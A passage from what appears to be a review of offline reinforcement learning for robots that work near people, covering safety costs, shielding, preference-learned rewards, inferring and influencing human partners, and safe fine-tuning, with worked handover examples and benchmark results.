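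For each recorded action, a scoring network sees what the camera showed afterwards, mixed in with N − 1 images from other recordings, and tries to pick out the right one. If it gives the right image a probability p, the recording gets the weight

w = exp(log(p · N) / β), limited to between 0.25 and 4.

With 100 images and β at 1.5, a probability of 0.03 gives a weight of about 2.1. A probability of 0.3 would give 9.7, which the limit reduces to 4. No recording can therefore count more than 16 times as much as another, which keeps training close to the original data. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the full method succeeded 55.6% of the time. Removing the limit lowered success to 49.1%, below the 54.3% achieved with equal weights.

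Zhang and colleagues tested reweighting on real robots in 12 tasks, with 20 trials each. When they trained a separate model for each robot, reweighting raised average success from 60.8% to 67.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they trained one model on data from all the robots and simulations, it raised success from 50.0% to 63.8%, which is stronger evidence that reweighting helps. Reweighting also reduced the loss in performance when the researchers corrupted the training data with noise, wrong instructions and cut-off recordings.

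None of the 12 tasks measured how a robot treats a person. In the Handover task, the robot passes an object between its own hands. With a person involved, the weights could favour the wrong recordings, because they measure how recognisable an action's result is, not whether it was good. For example, knocking someone's hand aside, which has a very recognisable result, could get more weight than pausing to wait, after which the person might do any of several things.

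## Adding explicit safety costs and safe-improvement guarantees

Conservative training keeps a policy close to the log, but an action can be common in the log and still hurt people. The simplest remedy is to subtract points from the reward for every injury. Suppose the arm bumps the worker's hand in 1% of slow handovers and 4% of medium ones, and that the returns of 6 for slow and 8 for medium don't account for these contacts. With a penalty of p points per contact, slow handovers are worth 6 − 0.01p and medium ones 8 − 0.04p, so medium is better if p is below about 67. With a penalty of 50, the arm would use medium speed every time and bump a hand in 4% of handovers, because the extra throughput outweighs the added expected penalty.

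The right penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. A penalty of 100 keeps the arm slow at first. Suppose the plant then gets busier and a manager doubles the value of speed, so that medium is worth 4 more than slow instead of 2. If engineers retrain the arm with the same penalty, it switches to medium, even though nobody decided that a bumped hand matters less.

### A limit instead of a price

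Constrained reinforcement learning records harm as a separate safety cost and puts a limit on it. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ,

where R and C are the policy's total discounted reward and cost, and κ is the limit. Offline versions also require the policy to stay close to the behaviour policy, because cost estimates for unrecorded actions are as unreliable as reward estimates.

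Suppose the limit is a contact rate of 2%, and let q be the share of handovers at medium speed. The contact rate is 0.01(1 − q) + 0.04q, which reaches 0.02 when q is one third. The best policy therefore picks medium speed at random for one third of handovers, for a return of ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 8 = 6.67. A fixed penalty would not produce this mixture, because it makes one speed better for every handover, except at a penalty of 66.7, where the two speeds tie.

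The standard solution, the Lagrangian method, uses a penalty λ that the algorithm keeps adjusting:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ).

The algorithm trains a policy π with the current λ, raises λ if the cost is over the limit, lowers it if the cost is under, and repeats. In the example, λ rises past 66.7 while the arm uses medium speed. The arm then switches to slow, which lowers the contact rate to 1%, so λ falls and the arm switches back to medium. Only the average over many rounds approaches one in three. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) lists instability among the drawbacks of Lagrangian methods.

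Offline, the algorithm also has to estimate the cost from the log. The policy favours actions whose cost estimates are too low, which is the overestimation problem with its sign reversed. If those errors keep the estimated cost under the limit, λ never rises.

### Choosing among low-cost actions

Koirala and colleagues avoid adjusting λ. They use implicit Q-learning to estimate one set of values for reward and another for cost, so both rest on recorded actions only. They then train a pair of networks on the log. An encoder compresses each state and action into 32 numbers, z, and a decoder turns z and the state back into an action. Each recorded action counts in this training with weight

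exp(2 · (V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a))),

where Q_c is the expected cost of the action and V_c is the cost value of the state. Low-cost actions therefore count more, and values of z near zero decode into actions that are both common and low in cost. Finally, another network learns to choose the z with the highest reward, but it can only output numbers between −ε and ε, with ε usually set to 0.25.

The weights depend on the scale of the cost, which a designer still has to choose. If a contact has a cost of 1, the cost values for slow and medium handovers are 0.01 and 0.04, and a slow handover gets only 1.06 times the weight of a medium one. If a contact has a cost of 50, the slow handover gets about 20 times the weight.

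This training does not use the limit κ. A designer controls caution mainly through ε, and Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory linking ε to the resulting cost. They raised ε to 0.6 for most tasks in one benchmark suite because costs there were well below the limit. Researchers can measure that margin in a simulator by running the policy, but doing the same beside a worker would mean counting how often the robot bumped the worker's hands.

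The researchers tested the method, LSPC-O, on 28 simulated tasks that included driving in traffic, steering around hazards and running under a speed limit. The table shows averages for two of the three benchmark suites. A cost of 1 is at the allowed limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrangian penalty to earlier offline methods, and FISOR aims for no violations.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward | Cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Cost |
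|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.43 | 3.37 | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Cloning of safe runs only | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.49 | 3.81 | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.26 | 2.43 | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| FISOR | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| LSPC-O | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

LSPC-O stayed under the safety-cost limit on all 28 tasks. The Lagrangian methods' costs averaged 2.4 to 3.8 times the limit, about as bad as behavior cloning, which ignores costs. A few tasks account for much of that excess. BCQ-Lag reached 18 times the limit on one running robot but stayed well under it on another.

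A policy that passes these tests can still do a lot of harm. The limits ranged from 10 to 80 cost units per episode. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a stricter limit of 5, but even that would be far too high if each unit were a blow to someone's hand.

The theory offers little reassurance either. Koirala and colleagues prove that the policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

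2C_max / (1 − γ)² · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)),

where C_max is the largest cost of a single step, and ε₁ and ε₂ bound how far the safe policy is from the learned policy and from the best one. With γ at 0.99, C_max at 1 and both distances at just 0.01, the bound is about 2,800, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Another theorem has the excess shrinking to zero as the log grows, at a rate where halving it takes about 16 times as much data. But its proof treats the states that the best policy visits as if they were distributed like those in the log, which distribution shift can make false.

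### What thirty clean handovers can show

The benchmark logs contain many violations, often with more unsafe runs than safe ones. A log recorded with people should contain very few. If such a log had 30 medium-speed handovers and the true contact rate was 4%, the chance of recording no contacts in them would be 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. If that happened, the algorithm would estimate a safety cost of zero for medium speed and use it every time, bumping workers at twice the permitted rate.

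Thirty handovers without contact rule out only contact rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A cautious algorithm could use 9.5% as its estimate for medium speed. If it knew the 1% rate for slow handovers exactly, it could then use medium speed about 12% of the time and stay within the 2% limit. If it also had only 30 contact-free handovers at slow speed, neither speed's estimate would meet the limit. Ruling out contact rates above 2% takes 149 handovers without contact, and ruling out an injury rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 without injury.

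Supervisors can make the log even less informative by preventing accidents. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robots that someone stops just before a collision. The last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot would have hit something a moment later. They warn that when a log contains few violations, existing methods often treat all of it as equally safe.

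Even an accurate average can hide who gets hurt and how badly. A contact rate of 2% could mean a rate of 20% for one worker in ten and no contacts for the rest. If a bump is assigned a cost of 1 and a crushed finger a cost of 100, crushing a finger once in 10,000 handovers adds only 0.01 to the average cost, which is half the limit.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore look at individual states. They call a state feasible if some policy could avoid every violation from there on. Their method, FOCAL, estimates the worst violation still to come under the safest policy. Training raises the reward in states that appear feasible and reduces the violation in the others, so no weight is needed to balance the two. FOCAL met the cost limits on every benchmark task the researchers tried.

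*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an expected cost of zero. In the handover example, that would rule out both speeds, because even slow handovers cause contact 1% of the time. A zero limit makes more sense for something the arm can always avoid, such as moving fast near a hand. Engineers can also prevent that with physical limits outside the policy. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues use a less strict rule that limits the probability of entering unsafe or unfamiliar states, and they tested it on hospital records.

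### Learning from collisions

Runs that end in collisions provide information that collision-free logs lack. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, used such runs to train a robot to navigate with a laser scanner and no map. They collected 200,000 steps from an existing controller driving a simulated robot around a cluttered room, with 90% of the steps from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

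They then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning. They estimated values from both sets of data, with collision runs making up 1.5% of each training batch, but trained the policy to copy actions only from successful runs. Collisions could therefore lower the estimated value of dangerous actions without giving the policy dangerous examples to copy. The table shows results from 50 routes in each of three simulated rooms, with standard deviations after the overall collision rates.

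| Training | Success | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% ± 3.7 | 30.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% ± 2.7 | 27.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning, everything mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% ± 3.0 | 32.4% |
| Collisions used for values only | 85.3% | 10.9% ± 1.6 | 25.3% |

The new method had the fewest collisions in every room, and mixing all the data had the most. But the spreads overlap, and the new method's gain over using only successes is just 1.4 percentage points.

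Mixing probably fails because implicit Q-learning weights each action by how it compares with others in the same state. Just before a crash, nearly every recorded action is bad, so the one that hits the wall looks average and the policy copies it with nearly normal weight. The mixed version also appears to have trained on collision data at its full 10% share, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping collision data out of policy training.

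At five steps per second, the collision data amount to more than an hour of driving that ended in crashes. Nobody could record such data with pedestrians. The simulated crashes were into obstacles, so a robot can learn from them how much room it needs to stop or turn, but not how a person reacts to its approach. In a real-world demonstration, the robot avoided one pedestrian who appeared suddenly.

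Xue and colleagues instead generate simulated violations. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cost function that also penalizes states close to a violation. The researchers check this function against the log and, where they have any, up to 100 real violations. A model of the environment, trained on the log, then simulates what could happen next, and the algorithm keeps the runs that break the rule. The method reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. With a worker, however, the environment model would have to predict what happens if the arm keeps moving toward them, which logs like HABIT rarely show.

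### Changing only what the data support

Safe policy improvement starts from a baseline, usually the behaviour policy, and changes it only where there is enough data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds on a version called SPIBB, which counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the best action whose count is above the threshold.

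Suppose a baseline made 50 slow, 45 medium and 5 fast handovers, and the threshold is 7. Fast keeps its 5%, and medium gets the other 95%. With a true return of −5 for fast, the average rises from 6.35 to 7.35. The guarantee is that

Pr(J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J is the expected return, ζ is an allowance for error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. "Safe" here means unlikely to earn much less than the baseline. The new policy still startles a worker in one handover out of twenty, because SPIBB relies on the baseline wherever data are scarce.

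A shield removes actions that are too likely to lead to harm. Engineers normally compute one from a known model of the environment, but Galesloot and colleagues derive it from the log. They put an interval around each estimated transition probability, extending on either side by

η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N)),

where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, and δ_T is the chance of error allowed for that one transition. For every action, they calculate the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The calculation assumes the worst probabilities inside the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. The shield permits an action only if the result is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk. SPIBB then improves a baseline from which the shield has already removed the forbidden actions.

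Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action also stays within the risk limit θ in the real environment. The new policy uses only permitted actions, so this guarantee applies to it even if the original baseline was unsafe. SPIBB's guarantee about returns still holds, but relative to the shielded baseline.

The intervals are wide for small logs. For example, with two speeds, two outcomes each (contact or no contact), and a total error chance of 10%, 30 clean handovers at one speed give an interval that reaches a contact rate of 27%. This calculation leaves out the prior that Galesloot and colleagues add to their estimates. With θ at 3%, slow handovers with an observed contact rate of 1% would pass only after about 5,500 recordings. The researchers acknowledge that tighter statistical methods would need fewer. If no action passes in some state,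 their program allows the actions closest to the threshold, but the proof no longer applies.

The researchers tested shielding on randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes and a small Pacman maze. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. Shielded policies did better when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded ones. On the other three problems, θ was 0.2, which would be far too high if the risk were injury.

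### When a person is part of the model

The proof covers each action separately and does not include risks already taken. Suppose the arm can stop for the day at any time without risk, and each slow handover has about a 1% chance of contact. Each handover passes a 3% threshold, because the arm could stop straight afterwards, but an arm that makes a hundred handovers has a 63% chance of at least one contact.

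The proof also assumes a finite set of states, a known list of unsafe ones, and a known map of which transitions are possible. Engineers could meet the first requirement by dividing the workspace into coarse zones, and force sensors could identify some unsafe contacts. The map is harder to build because someone would have to list everything a worker might do. If nobody includes a hand coming from behind the arm, the calculation gives that event a probability of zero.

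Fixed transition probabilities are the least realistic assumption. Suppose medium-speed handovers bump patient workers 1% of the time and hurried workers 31% of the time, which averages 4% at the first plant. At the second plant, where 60% of workers are hurried, the average is 19%. If slow handovers still bump workers 1% of the time, the policy that uses medium speed for one handover in three would cause contact in 7% of handovers instead of 2%. The contact rate could also rise within a single plant if workers became more hurried as they got used to the arm.

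The robot may also be unable to tell whether a worker is in a hurry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) shows that shields can work when part of the state is hidden. In its experiments, only the shielded agents always followed the safety rule. But those shields need a model of everything relevant to safety, which for a handover would include how workers' intentions change.

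### Rewards from comparing trajectories

Another way to avoid setting a numerical penalty for harm is to learn a reward from comparisons between segments of behaviour. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots in crowds. It takes 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from a simulated log and labels each pair by a fixed rule. If only one segment contains a collision, the other is better. Otherwise, the segment that gets closer to the goal is better, with a small adjustment for time spent too close to pedestrians.

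The labels are probabilities. A segment without a collision beats one with a collision with probability 0.9, and greater progress wins with probability 0.7 before the adjustment. A neural network then learns rewards whose totals reproduce these probabilities:

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Although the rule puts collisions first, the learned reward is again a single number. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reward difference of ln 9, about 2.2, and 0.7 corresponds to about 0.85. If the network fitted these labels exactly, better progress in three segments would outweigh a collision in one. The adjustment for closeness is also weak. It lowers the 0.7 by at most 0.1, so a segment in which the robot crowds someone throughout still gets the higher probability if the robot gets slightly closer to its goal.

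Chen and colleagues used the learned reward with three offline algorithms and compared it with a handcrafted reward and two other rewards learned from preferences. The table shows the share of 500 test runs that ended in a collision.

| Reward | Implicit Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 6.2% | 63.6% | 13.0% |
| From human-labelled preferences | 6.8% | 17.4% | 7.0% |
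| From preferences, corrected for label errors | 7.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| SPLC | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.4% |

The choice of reward greatly affected conservative Q-learning. With the handcrafted reward, it collided far more often than the policy that generated the logged data, which collided in 23.6% of runs. With implicit Q-learning, SPLC led to four fewer collisions in 500 runs than the handcrafted reward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With TD3+BC, human-labelled preferences led to slightly fewer collisions than SPLC, but the robot ran out of time in 30.8% of runs.

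The six simulated pedestrians all followed the same collision-avoidance rule. In a real-world demonstration, a small wheeled robot reached its target among five people without hitting anyone, but the researchers did not report how comfortable those people felt. SPLC's preferences come entirely from a rule set by its designers.

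## Adapting to each person, and the risk of steering them

Pessimism and cost limits produce one policy for everyone. At the second plant, where 40% of workers are patient, an arm that could distinguish them from hurried workers would average 7.2 per handover instead of 6. Nobody labels the workers, so the arm has to infer each person's type from their behavior.

### Inferring the type of partner

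Suppose patient workers turn towards the approaching arm 80% of the time, and hurried workers 20% of the time. If a new worker turns, Bayes' rule gives

P(patient | turns) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

Medium speed is better when the probability is above 70%, so the arm switches to it. If the worker doesn't turn, the probability falls to 14% and the arm stays slow. But one glance is weak evidence. Using it raises the average return only from 6 to 6.12, and more than a quarter of the medium-speed handovers still go to hurried workers.

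The arm's choice of speed also depends on the probability it starts from. If a worker turns once and then fails to turn, the two observations cancel out. An arm that started from 40% then goes back to slow speed, but one that started from the 90% in the first plant's log stays at medium.

Some situations reveal more than others. If both types respond to slow handovers in the same way, a slow handover reveals nothing, while a single medium one settles the question. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such informative situations critical decision points. They score each state by how much people with different goals would differ in their next action:

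M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)), summed over all pairs of goals i and j,

where πᵢ gives the probable actions of someone with goal i, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Their robot plans several moves ahead and steers the person towards high-scoring states, while still making progress on the task. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. The robot needs a list of possible goals and of ways to pursue them, and Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally and never change goals midway.

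In the handover example, testing each new worker at medium speed reduces reward by 3 on average and then raises it by 1.2 per handover, so the gains exceed the loss by the third handover after the test. The loss falls on hurried workers, who each get one handover that is too fast so that the arm can identify them.

### Learning hidden strategies from a log

Hong and colleagues do not use a list of types. Their method lets a person's latent strategy z change at any step, whereas some earlier work kept it fixed until the end of an episode. A robot can therefore influence someone's plan and then respond to the new one within the same game.

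An encoder f estimates z from h, the last few steps of the interaction. Nobody can observe the true z, so the researchers train the encoder together with a decoder d that uses z to predict the next state:

maximise E[log d(s′ | s, a, z)] − E[KL(f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z))].

The first term favours accurate predictions. Suppose the log contains two moments when the kitchen looks the same and the robot does the same thing, but one partner then walks to the onions and the other to the tomatoes. The decoder can predict both only if the encoder gives the two moments different values of z. The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because p₀ is the estimate from the previous step, this term discourages the inferred strategy from changing sharply between steps.

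For *Overcooked*, Hong and colleagues simplified the decoder to predict only which of six actions the partner would take. The encoder reads the last four states and summarises the partner in eight numbers. That is enough to tell where the partner is heading, but the policy can use a preference the partner showed a minute ago only if it is still visible in those four states.

The researchers then train conservative Q-learning with z as an extra input, so the Q-value becomes Q(s, a, z). Standing in front of the onions can have a high value when the partner is walking towards them and a low value when the partner has already chosen tomatoes. Bellman updates also pass later rewards back to the action that changed the partner's plan, so influencing people becomes a way to earn reward.

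The conservative penalty still applies only to the robot's actions. A person who behaves unlike anyone in the logged data is also represented by eight numbers, and the policy uses them as it would for anyone else.

### What happened with real partners

Hong and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with the same ten people as partners. They recorded 30 games of 400 steps for each method and kitchen layout, or about three games per person.

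The first set used ordinary conservative Q-learning without the encoder. The researchers took logged games that people had played under the ordinary rules or with a side task, and changed the rewards to suit a new goal. A soup was worth double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered it, and in the other if it contained only tomatoes. The learned policy earned more than a clone of all the recorded players, a clone of the ten best games, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent in a simulator with a population of artificial players.

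In this experiment, the agent combined separate recorded habits and set a plate down beside its partner. In the researchers' example, the partner put down an onion to serve the soup. This was the better division of work because the partner stood closer to the delivery point.

The second set tested the encoder in two kitchens where players could block each other. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded 20 games in which one player knew that tomato soups were worth double and the other knew only that they lacked some information, so the informed player had a reason to steer the other. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner headed for the tomatoes. Unlike the plate manoeuvre, blocking may well have been in the log, and Hong and colleagues do not present it as new.

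Policies that used the partner's recent behaviour did much better than behaviour cloning or conservative Q-learning on the current state alone. The encoder also beat a policy that received the same history as a plain input. The researchers suggest that how people behave and how to influence them are easier to learn separately. An offline version of LILI, an earlier method for learning a partner's strategy, also did worse than the encoder.

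To check whether the agent was simply better at cooking, the researchers paired every policy with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the policies earned about the same reward, so the agent's advantage with real people depended on how those people responded. The test does not show how much of that advantage came from changing people's plans and how much came from keeping up with plans that varied anyway, because the scripted partner's plan never changed. The researchers also point out that rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Some of that increase would occur with any partner, because no soup is cooking when a game begins.

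### Whether steering helps or harms

Hong and colleagues think the agent's influence helped the people in the kitchen. People who didn't know about the tomato bonus could not earn it reliably, and the agent's blocking led the pair to a better result. A robot arm could similarly help a worker by placing the next part where it is easiest to pick up. A robot can hardly avoid influencing people, because they respond to whatever it does.

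However, "better" here means better according to the reward. If someone mistakenly gave the bonus to onions, the same algorithm could learn to block the tomatoes. Hong and colleagues warn that influence can harm people as well as help them, and compare the danger to recommender systems that waste people's time or polarise them. They want future agents to account for their own uncertainty about what people value, which the agent in these experiments did not do.

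Sagheb and colleagues define a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original policy did and the person behaves differently because of it. The definition does not require the person to benefit or to know about the influence. A robot arm that hurried workers into skipping their pauses could meet it, and a safety cost on contact would not measure this harm.

People may dislike being steered even when nothing goes wrong. In the lane-merging study by Mun and colleagues, one controller behaved unpredictably so that drivers would not assume it would yield. Drivers gave way to it more than to the predictable controller, but its median ratings for trust and comfort were both 2 out of 7, while the predictable controller's were both 5. A third controller, which switched between the two styles, was about as effective as the unpredictable one at making drivers give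 way and scored 3 for trust and 4 for comfort. These controllers planned with a model of drivers and did not use offline reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues measured rewards, which do not indicate whether their participants minded being blocked.

Steering can also be physically dangerous. Blocking someone in a game delays them by a few seconds, but a real robot arm has to move into the space the person is reaching for, and the two collide if the person doesn't change course. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method that lets a robot influence a person only while the robot still has a safe way out. SLIDE predicts several ways the person might move in response to the robot's plan. It then trains the robot against a simulated opponent that can make any movement within the predicted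 range, including the worst one for the robot.

In 1,000 simulated trials, two arms reached for objects on a table, with neither given the other's target. A controller with no safety measures collided in 28.5% of trials, and SLIDE in 1.9%. A method that ignored the predictions and planned for the worst possible human movement collided in 1.4%, but took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach an object, compared with 1.9 for SLIDE. The simulated person followed a rule written by the researchers, and SLIDE learned in a simulator instead of from a fixed log. Its protection also depends on the predictions, because the robot did not train for movements to which the model assigns too low a probability.

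### Learning from a new user

An encoder learns to distinguish people only by differences that are useful in the logged data. A robot that keeps learning after deployment could adjust to someone unlike anyone in the log. In this approach, called offline-to-online learning, the robot starts with a policy trained on the log and fine-tunes it through new interaction.

*Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) presents ORBIT, an offline reinforcement learning method meant for devices such as assistive robots whose users can give only noisy commands. In the study, 12 participants used their eyes to steer a point through simulated rooms to one of four corners. A webcam turned their gaze into 128 numbers, which the interface had to convert into a direction and speed.

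The log contained 1,200 attempts by one expert, the paper's first author, using a simple interface that moved the point in the direction the user looked. The only reward was 1 for a successful attempt. ORBIT uses implicit Q-learning and, like Hong and colleagues' method, an encoder that summarises what the person wants. But it trains this encoder to predict rewards instead of the partner's next action. To predict whether reaching a certain corner will count as success, the summary must contain information about which corner the user is aiming for.

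A network could fail to learn this and base its predictions on the position alone. Gao and colleagues therefore trained it on mismatched pairs as well, combining the position from one attempt with the summary from another, and labelled those pairs as failures. In a test with simulated users and no fine-tuning, ORBIT succeeded 95.2% of the time when trained with the mismatched pairs and 29.7% without them. Implicit Q-learning without the encoder reached 28.5%. Cloning only the successful attempts, a much simpler method, reached 90.0%.

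Each real participant made 100 attempts with the simple interface and 200 with ORBIT, which updated itself after every attempt using equal amounts of old and new data. On average, ORBIT outperformed the simple interface after 100 attempts, or about half an hour. For the expert who had recorded the log, ORBIT outperformed it within 20 attempts and eventually succeeded every time. The benefit was larger for participants whose gaze signals resembled the expert's and for those who had struggled with the simple interface. Some participants who were already good with the simple interface did slightly worse with ORBIT.

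The log made this learning feasible. In simulation, an interface that learned entirely online, without the log, succeeded only 17.9% of the time after 500 attempts. Fine-tuning also let users and the interface develop ways of giving commands that were not in the log. Such co-adaptation can make a fixed policy fail, but here it was partly the aim. A mistake in the simulated rooms delayed a participant by a few seconds, whereas a wheelchair that learned in the same way would make mistakes while carrying its user.

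### Fine-tuning in a crowd that cannot see the robot

*Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning* applies the same idea to a robot crossing a crowd. It starts from a decision transformer, a network that takes recent states and a target return and outputs an action that tended to go with such returns in the log. If the target stays fixed during fine-tuning and the crowd is too dense for the robot to achieve it, the robot may push through aggressively. The method instead predicts an achievable return from how the pedestrians are moving and uses that as the target. It also mixes old and new experience, giving more weight to the runs that matter most for learning.

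The table gives results from 500 simulated tests with five pedestrians.

| Method | Training | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance rule, as in the log | None | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Offline | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| Decision transformer | Offline | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Online decision transformer | Offline, then online | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| New method | Offline, then online | 99.6% | 0.4% |
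| SARL | Online | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The two fine-tuned methods collided far less often than the purely offline ones. The new method had two collisions and SARL, which learned online from the start, had five, but this difference could be due to chance.

The pedestrians in these tests, like those in the log, could not see the robot, so fine-tuning in the same kind of crowd could not teach the policy how people react to a robot. The policy learned to dodge people who never make room. That may be a cautious starting point, but real pedestrians also stop to look, step aside in the same direction as the robot, or walk up to it. In a real-world trial, the robot passed five pedestrians without hitting any, but that is too few to show how it handles such reactions.

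Fine-tuning with real pedestrians would supply the missing reactions but would expose people to the robot's mistakes. If the robot began with the offline decision transformer's collision rate of 19%, it would hit someone in about 19 of its first 100 crossings.

### The risks that fine-tuning brings back

Performance can fall before it improves. Suppose pessimistic training has left the arm with estimates of 4 for medium handovers and 3 for slow ones, when the true values are 8 and 6. The arm tries one slow handover, receives 6 and moves its estimate for slow handovers halfway, to 4.5. Slow now looks better than medium, so the arm switches to the worse action until it tries medium again. Here the arm only loses some throughput, but if it explores by trying a fast handover, it startles the worker.

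Such drops have been observed, at least in simulation. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) fine-tuned a simulated hopping robot with implicit Q-learning, the algorithm that ORBIT builds on. Performance fell drastically at first and surpassed that of the starting policy only by the end of a million steps. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a median recovery time of 12,000 steps over 24 runs, and 38,000 in the slowest. A robot that acts ten times a second would therefore behave worse for 20 minutes in the median case and about an hour in the slowest. The paper recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

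Designers have to decide how much fine-tuning may change what the robot learned offline. *ANCHOR* (2026) finds that performance can collapse if fine-tuning stops using the old log, but that keeping the conservative penalty can limit how good the policy becomes. It therefore keeps the policy close to the pre-trained one at first and gradually relaxes that constraint. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the right balance between stability and change depends on how well the pre-trained policy performs compared with the behavior recorded in the log.

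A robot that works with people may need to change its old behaviour. If workers now pull back from medium handovers, anchoring the arm to its pre-trained policy makes it continue those handovers for longer. Removing the anchor early would help these workers, but it would also let the arm act on a few misleading observations.

Another approach is to train several policies offline and use early results to choose which one to fine-tune. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this because pre-trained policies can perform arbitrarily badly in a real environment. It estimates how much each policy is likely to improve and favours those that are promising or still uncertain. In human-robot interaction, someone would have to work with the robot while it tried the uncertain policies.

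*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds protection during fine-tuning on real robots. A learned model predicts whether each proposed action will soon lead to a failure, and if the risk is above a limit, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends fine-tuning behind a safety layer or with limited authority, and warns that offline-to-online learning is "not a loophole around safety". Once the policy collects new data, it must meet the same requirements as any other system that learns online.

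### Guidance that the operator can resist

A robot can also use what it learned offline to advise a person who stays in control. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* describes a system in which an operator moves two leader arms by hand and two robot arms copy them. When a movement looks likely to fail, the leader arms become harder to push in that direction.

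The log contains successful and failed attempts by experts and novices, with no assistance. Every step of a successful attempt gets a reward of +1, and every step of a failed one gets −1. Conservative Q-learning turns these labels into a success score for each movement, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The penalty on unrecorded actions means that unfamiliar movements also score low. The strength of the guidance is

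g = σ(κ · (τ − score)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, τ is a threshold and κ sets how abruptly the guidance comes on. With τ at 0.5 and κ at 10, a score of 0.8 gives a strength of 0.05, which the operator would barely notice, while a score of 0.2 gives 0.95. A second network suggests a better direction. The system limits the resulting forces, and the robot arms still follow the operator's hands.

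The researchers tested ten tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, with 40 trials per task for each method.

| Method | Successes per task, out of 40 | All 400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Value-guided arms | 38–40 | 98.5% |
| FACTR, with force feedback | 34–38 | 90.0% |
| GELLO, without force feedback | 31–36 | 82.0% |
| Virtual-reality control | 27–34 | 77.3% |

The guided arms were also faster than the other three systems on every task, and on average took about 15% less time than FACTR. People using their own hands were faster still. They picked up and uncapped a pen in 7 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for the guided arms.

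The systems in these comparisons differ in hardware as well as guidance. FACTR is the closest match because it also lets operators feel forces from the robot, but the results include no trials using the same leader arms with the guidance turned off. The paper says that guidance reduces the operator's workload but reports no measure of it. Nobody shared the robot's workspace, and in the cup handover one robot arm passed the cup to the other.

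The guidance also steers the operator, though more openly than a plate left on a counter or a blocked path. The operator can feel it and push through, which is valuable when the score is wrong. The score can be wrong because pessimism treats unfamiliar movements as risky, so an operator who finds a new way to free a jammed lid may meet resistance just when that movement is needed. The researchers also warn that the score may become less reliable with a different gripper or material, and that the suggested direction can conflict with how objects are touching, which makes the arms oscillate in the operator's hands.

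## Detecting unfamiliar situations and handing over to a cautious controller

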